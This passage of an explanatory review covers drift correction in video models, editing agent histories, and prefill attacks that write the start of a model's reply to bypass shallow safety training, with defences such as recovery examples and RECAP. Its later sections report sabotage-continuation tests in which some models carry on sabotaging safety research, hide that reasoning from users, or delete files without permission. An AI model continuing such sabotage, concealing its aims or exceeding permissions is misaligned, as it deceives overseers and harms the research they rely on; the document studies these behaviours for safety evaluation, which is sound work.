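‖ corrected prediction with generated history − original prediction with clean history ‖² / ‖Δ‖²

This loss is 1 with no correction and 0 with a perfect one. In one test on held-out clips, the add-on closed about 85% of the gap. A later stage runs the model with the add-on and, as in DAgger, adds the new rollouts to the training set. It also penalises the error that each corrected block causes in the next.

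The clean histories can come from the model itself. It can generate a five-second clip all at once, without a rollout, and such clips don't drift. Wang and colleagues used 300 of them, in some runs with 40 real clips added. Training took about a day on one GPU, and the add-on merges into the model's weights, so generation costs no more than before. They measured the results on 50-second videos for 128 prompts:

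| Model | Drift (lower is better) | Image quality (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.27 | 44.8 |
| Clean Forcing, no real clips | 1.65 | 66.9 |
| Clean Forcing, with 40 real clips | −0.16 | 67.0 |
| Self Forcing | 1.08 | 69.3 |
| SkyReels-V2 | 1.00 | 61.5 |

Self Forcing and SkyReels-V2 needed far more training. The same recipe reduced drift from 11.99 to 2.80 in a model that other researchers had trained, and from 15.65 to 0.97 in one ten times as large. People who compared the last ten seconds of the videos preferred Clean Forcing to the original model in 93% of cases and to Self Forcing in 84%. They had no clear overall preference between Clean Forcing and SkyReels-V2, but judged SkyReels-V2 more stable in 79% of cases. Its higher frame rate may have influenced them.

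The method works only if the bias it removes is large and repeatable. In Self Forcing, which already drifts little, the difference between the predictions was about a tenth as large and only 65% to 80% systematic. Adding a corrector to Self Forcing raised drift from 1.08 to 8.3. Each model also needs its own corrector, because a corrector trained on a closely related version lost most of its effect on drift.

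Corrected videos tend to stay close to their opening scene. The version with real clips scored 0.80 for similarity between the first and last fifths of a video, compared with 0.49 for Self Forcing. Wang and colleagues suggest that the add-on learns to favour what fits its clean references, many of which are five-second clips where little changes.

### Keeping the first frames

The opening frames of a rollout have had the least time to drift, so a simple remedy is to keep them in the history permanently as *anchor frames* and let only later frames slide out. Rolling Forcing relies on this method.

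Wang and colleagues tried several kinds of history on the model from other researchers mentioned above. The model compresses five seconds of video into 21 frames, and its normal history holds the latest 21. They used 16 prompts for each setting:

| History | Drift | Similarity of opening and ending |
|---|---|---|
| Latest 21 frames | 11.07 | 0.25 |
| All frames so far | 16.34 | 0.45 |
| First block always kept | 8.48 | 0.41 |
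| Half the history reserved for the first frames | 5.29 | 0.66 |
| Clean Forcing, latest 21 frames | 3.94 | 0.69 |
| Clean Forcing, half reserved for the first frames | 3.23 | 0.79 |

Keeping every frame gave the most drift, even though the full history includes the clean opening. By the end of a 50-second video, the first block makes up less than 2% of that history, and most of the rest has drifted. The history is also about ten times as long as the clips this kind of model trains on, so its length could also contribute to the drift. The gain from reserving half the history is clearer than the gain from keeping just the first block, which is within the margin of error with only 16 prompts.

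Anchor frames take up space that recent frames could use, and they pull the video back towards its opening. The similarity score overstates this pull, because the original model's endings differ from their openings partly through loss of quality. The pull is still a problem when the scene is supposed to change. In a tour of a house, frames of the entrance contain little information about the kitchen and could make the model more likely to draw the wrong room.

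### Editing an agent's history

A language agent's history contains instructions, tool results and the agent's earlier attempts, and a program can edit all of these between steps. Deleting old turns (trimming) helped in the running-sum task, where they are never needed.

Whether trimming helps elsewhere depends on how often the agent needs the deleted information. Suppose old errors reduce an agent's accuracy from 95% to 85% per step, and trimming restores it to 95%, except on steps that need deleted information, where accuracy is 50%. If 5% of steps need that information, overall accuracy after trimming is 93%, compared with 85% if the errors are left in. If 25% of steps need it, overall accuracy is 84%, and trimming does slightly worse than leaving the errors in. Trimming improves accuracy only when fewer than about 22% of steps need deleted information.

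Removing a single bad attempt can help more than labelling it as wrong, since labelled drafts still lowered accuracy in experiments by Cheng and colleagues. Deleting a draft would restore the original conditions, but something has to identify it as wrong first. The agent also loses the record that the approach failed, so it may try it again.

A summary can keep such information in less space, but its value depends on whether it is correct. In Serval's experiments, reminders of the correct count kept the model on track, but the model also carried a wrong count forward. A summary that an agent writes itself could pass on a mistake in the same way, and if the original turns are gone, nothing in the history contradicts it. The summary can also state a guess as fact. Copying tool results and user instructions word for word avoids some of these errors but makes the history longer.

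Restarting removes all of the model's earlier attempts and keeps only the task. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* recommends putting everything the user has said into a new conversation. In its experiments, spreading the instructions over several turns lowered scores by 25 points on average, so a restart that leaves nothing out could recover up to that much. Restarting also discards correct intermediate work, which matters little for a short question but a lot for a day-long programming task.

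Restarting an agent doesn't undo its actions. If it has already edited five of ten files, a new run given only the original instructions may edit those five again. The new history therefore needs a record of what has changed, preferably taken from the files rather than from the agent's account of its work.

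## Histories written by someone else

An operator who can edit a model's history can also prefill it with text that the system attributes to the model but that a person, a program or another model wrote. Developers train models to behave well mostly on ordinary conversations, and this behavior may not extend to histories the model would never have produced. For example, models that normally refuse harmful requests do so less reliably when someone else has written the start of their reply.

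### Why safety training can be shallow

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, trace this weakness to safety training that mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. The chain rule shows how this can happen. Let x be a harmful request and h a harmful reply that starts with the token h₁:

p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) · p(rest of h | x, h₁)

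Training can make the product tiny by shrinking only the first factor. In the extreme case, the first factor is 0 and the second is still 1, so the model never gives the harmful reply on its own but would complete it if someone else supplied h₁.

The usual training methods do little to teach a model to stop once it has begun a harmful reply. In supervised training, the model imitates replies written by people, and people don't write replies that start to help with a crime and then refuse halfway through. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the model is trained on its own replies, so it seldom practises recovering from openings it has learned to avoid. Suppose one reply in 1,000 begins badly and the model then always carries on. If a safe reply gets a reward of 1 and a harmful one gets 0, the average reward is 0.999, so learning to stop halfway could add at most 0.001.

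Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with their base models. In harmful replies, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two versions' predictions was much larger at the first few tokens than later on. Starting the base models' replies with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the share of harmful replies from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma-7B, even though these models had no safety training. In ordinary text such an apology leads to a refusal, so a base model can already complete one. Training a model to begin with such words would be enough to pass most ordinary safety tests.

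### Recovery examples

The remedy that Qi and colleagues propose is to train on replies that begin badly and turn back. Each *recovery example* consists of a harmful request x, the first k tokens of a harmful reply, and a refusal r. Only the refusal counts in the loss:

loss = −log p(r | x, h₁, …, h_k)

Half the time k is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 such examples. They also mixed in harmless instructions paired with the original model's answers, to keep the model useful.

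The resulting texts are incoherent because a refusal interrupts the harmful reply mid-sentence, so ordinary training data lack them. Other training on flawed histories requires finding the right continuation, but here a refusal is an acceptable target after any part of a harmful reply.

When the history already contained 5 to 40 tokens of a harmful reply, the original model completed it harmfully in 42% to 57% of cases and the retrained model in 3% to 5%. The retrained model also better resisted attacks that don't alter the reply, though one still succeeded 18.4% of the time, down from 36.5%. Retraining reduced usefulness only slightly. Judges preferred the retrained model's answers to those of an older model 49.5% of the time, compared with 51.8% for the original model.

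These tests used shorter openings than the longest ones in training, so they don't show whether the model would also turn back after 500 tokens. Further training on harmful examples could still undo much of the protection. To prevent this, Qi and colleagues tried a loss that strongly discourages changes to the model's predictions for the first five tokens. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the original model gave harmful replies in 88.9% of cases with the ordinary loss and 4.6% with the new one. Even harmless fine-tuning, on summaries of dialogues, had raised the rate from 1.5% to 23.4%, and the new loss kept it at 3.2% with summaries of nearly the same quality. This supports the idea that the protection depends mostly on the first tokens. The defence works only where the company that owns the model also controls the fine-tuning.

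### Later defences

Several later methods try to make safety training affect more of the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains in stages, which suppressed unsafe tokens between positions 20 and 100 of a harmful reply 2.7 times as strongly as standard training on preferred and rejected replies. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) treats the weakness as unfinished training and continues the training where it fell short. In one test, harmful replies fell from 369 to 63 out of 384. The repair was less complete for models that had lost their safety training through fine-tuning, where attacks that supply part of the reply still succeeded 44.5% of the time.

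*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) works during generation. Partway through a reply, a program inserts the marker that normally opens the model's turn and reads the model's internal activations at that point. These activations distinguish harmful replies from harmless ones much better than those at the last generated word, and the distinction gets clearer as the reply gets longer. The model therefore seems to have the information it needs to stop a harmful reply, even while it continues writing it.

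In thinking models, the start of the reasoning also needs protecting. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several models the first 200 words of another model's reasoning about harmful requests. On its own, the source model gave safe replies 72% of the time, and two of the models moved towards that rate when they continued its reasoning. A small model rose from 14% safe replies to 51%, while Qwen3-4B fell from 95% to 84%.

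Their training method, RECAP, extends the idea of recovery examples to reinforcement learning. In half of the safety examples, the model has to continue from 500 words of flawed reasoning by another model. The flawed reasoning is unsafe if the request is harmful and overcautious if it is harmless. Only the final answer earns a reward, and the training updates only the tokens that the model itself wrote. The comparison model had the same data and the same kind of reinforcement learning, but no planted reasoning. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the scores were:

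| Test | Ordinary reinforcement learning | RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| Safe replies to harmful requests | 96.8% | 99.7% |
| The same, after flawed reasoning | 79.2% | 98.7% |
| Safe replies to disguised harmful requests | 72.9% | 88.8% |
| Helpfulness on harmless requests that look harmful | 78.0% | 91.9% |

Only the second row involves planted text, so practice at recovering also improved the model's behavior after ordinary histories. The last row rules out the simplest explanation, that the model had just learned to refuse more.

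Training with planted safe reasoning made the model less safe than training with no planted reasoning, apparently because the model could earn the reward by following the reasoning it was given. Planting flawed reasoning in every safety example worked less well than planting it in only some of them, because the model then got no practice at starting its own reasoning safely.

Flawed reasoning from a different family of models worked almost as well. By contrast, Wu, Kapur and colleagues found that training on artificial errors barely helps models correct their own. Harmful reasoning may be easier to recognise because the request already shows that something is wrong, whereas a calculation error could be on any line.

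Companies can also stop outsiders from writing text as the model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, outside users have generally been unable to write part of the model's reply since Claude Opus 4.6. This doesn't help with open models, because anyone who runs one controls its whole history.

### Taking over sabotage

Agents can misbehave after a bad history even when nobody makes a harmful request. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests whether models would undermine AI safety research if an AI company used them as research agents. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a round of these tests on four models. AISI's later report, *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (April 2026), covers a larger set of 297 scenarios and adds a continuation test.

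In the ordinary version, the model carries out a whole research task on its own, and other models and human reviewers check the record for sabotage. The scenarios differ in the purpose and method of the research, and in whether it threatens the tested model's continued operation. None of the four models sabotaged the work unprompted.

In the continuation test, the sabotage has already begun. A separate model writes a realistic record of an agent that reasons about sabotage and starts to carry it out. The testers cut this record at various points and give it to the model under test as its own history. They then check whether the model reports and repairs the damage or actively continues. In June, the institute ran the test again with more realistic environments, and Anthropic published the results:

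| Model | Continued sabotage, April 2026 | Continued sabotage, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% | Not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Not reported | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Not reported | 14% |

The two columns are not directly comparable, because the April tests of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 used pre-release versions and the June tests used the released ones. The environments also changed, so either the model or the environment could explain why Mythos Preview fell from 7% to 2%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that an even earlier version continued in 12% of cases. All four models in the June column faced the same environments, so the changed environments cannot explain Mythos 5's high rate. Mythos 5 did not sabotage any research unprompted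 either. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the institute did not get to test the next version, Mythos 5.1, before its release.

UK AISI also compared the models' private reasoning with what they told the user. Among the April cases where a model continued sabotage already reasoned about in the history, Mythos Preview reasoned about sabotage but presented its work as harmless 65% of the time, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The older models mostly didn't do this even though they faced the same kind of history, in which an agent hides its aims and which could itself make further hiding more likely. The institute does not know the cause.

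Anthropic was disappointed by Mythos Preview's result but considers the weakness fairly narrow, because the model improved on most other measures, including cooperation with planted text about conventional misuse. That judgment depends partly on how the model responds to a history it did not write.

### Recognising a planted turn

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, measured how often models recognise text that someone else has written in their name. A model may reject harmful text for its content alone, so they used trivial choices, such as between indie and blockbuster games, and kept only questions that a model answered the same way in all seven rewordings. They then inserted text arguing for the other option as the start of the model's reasoning, the first 25 or so words of its answer, or a complete earlier turn.

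The study measures two things. *Detection* means that the model, when asked afterwards, says that some of its earlier text was not its own. *Resistance* means that its final answer departs from the planted position. For Claude Opus 4.5, the results were:

| Planted text | Detected | Detected but followed anyway | Resisted without detecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
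| Opening of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Complete earlier turn | 9% | 4% | 28% |

When nobody had altered the history, the model never reported tampering. These rates are low estimates because the model had to answer immediately. With stronger prompting, it detected 95% of planted reasoning. But that reasoning appeared as visible text between tags, a format the model rarely uses for casual questions and usually cited in its explanations.

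Detection and resistance depend on different features of the planted text. When another model rephrased the text without changing its argument, the odds that Opus 4.5 would detect it rose nearly fivefold, while resistance hardly changed. When the text argued against the model's preference instead of for it, the odds of resistance rose about 32-fold, while the odds of detection rose less than twofold. A model can therefore return to its usual answer without noticing the interference, or go along with the argument even after noticing an unfamiliar style.

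The same gap between resistance and detection appeared with moral questions and statements about seeking power. When the planted text was the start of the reasoning, resistance rose from 49% to 87%, but detection fell almost to chance. The model's responses typically attributed the planted answer to a leading question or described it as the model's own mistake.

Long records of agents' work make it harder to tell what a model has recognised. Some models were more likely to claim a piece of programming work as their own if it had succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro said it remembered the thinking behind a repair that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had made. Opus 4.6 disowned almost everything, including most of its own successful work. In one set of conversations, the testing software had left hidden tags in some messages, and removing them reduced how often Opus 4.5 disowned the text from 34% to 10%.

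### Whether the test measures conduct

A test with a planted history may therefore measure how a model reacts to strangeness as well as how willing it is to misbehave. Suppose a model recognises 40% of planted histories and never continues sabotage in those, but continues it in 10% of the rest. The measured sabotage rate is 6%. If a newer version recognises 90% of them and is otherwise unchanged, the rate falls to 1%, which looks like a large improvement in conduct. Strangeness could also raise the measured rate, since good conduct may not extend to unfamiliar histories.

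The size of this effect is unclear. Wang and colleagues ran their own continuation test with 500 artificial records of agents misbehaving, for example by stealing data. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 said in 88% of cases that the earlier turns were not its own. They had no real records of the model behaving this badly for comparison, so it is unknown how often it would wrongly disown real turns of this kind. When models only have to continue a conversation, they almost never mention a replaced turn. A change of style also barely affected resistance in the trivial choices, which suggests that strangeness alone has little effect.

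Models do behave differently when they have a reason to be suspicious. Opus 4.5's resistance rose by 17 to 45 percentage points after a warning that some of its turns might be planted. When asked, every model in the April sabotage tests could reliably tell the scenarios from real use, but fewer than 4% of the continuation records contained an unprompted remark about being tested.

Using real records doesn't fully avoid the problem. Anthropic took logs of programming sessions in which a model had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission, cut them off just before that point, and had models continue from there. Mythos Preview acted less destructively than Opus 4.6, but the size of the difference depended heavily on which model had produced the original session.

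Planted histories are still useful. If several models share a research environment, one may inherit another's unfinished work, including sabotage. The history would then be as foreign to the model in actual use as it is in the test, and in both cases the model should find the damage and report it. Planted histories also let testers study situations that may be too rare to observe otherwise. If a model began sabotage once in 100,000 tasks, testers would need to run about 300,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

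Wang and colleagues add that a misaligned model would find it hard to pass such tests consistently. It would have to distinguish planted misconduct from its own, always object to the planted kind, and never accidentally reveal its own. This argument is strongest for a model that passes on purpose. A model could also object to planted text because the style is unfamiliar, without intending to deceive anyone. It would then pass without being any safer when continuing a history it wrote itself.

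A failure is therefore stronger evidence than a pass. Mythos 5's 14% rate shows that some histories lead it to continue sabotage, whether or not it finds them strange. Opus 4.8's 1% rate could be low partly because it recognized the histories as strange. UK AISI thinks models that continue sabotage may also be more likely to start it in situations the tests don't cover, but nobody has established this link.

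Better imitation could reduce the doubt. For the trivial choices, the tested model wrote the planted text. Showing it five of its own ordinary answers first cut detection by Opus 4.5 from 34%, 35% and 9% to 6%, 0% and 0%. Testers could do the same for sabotage, although a well-behaved model may refuse to write the record. They could also plant harmless histories of the same style and length, and measure how often the model denies that those are its own.
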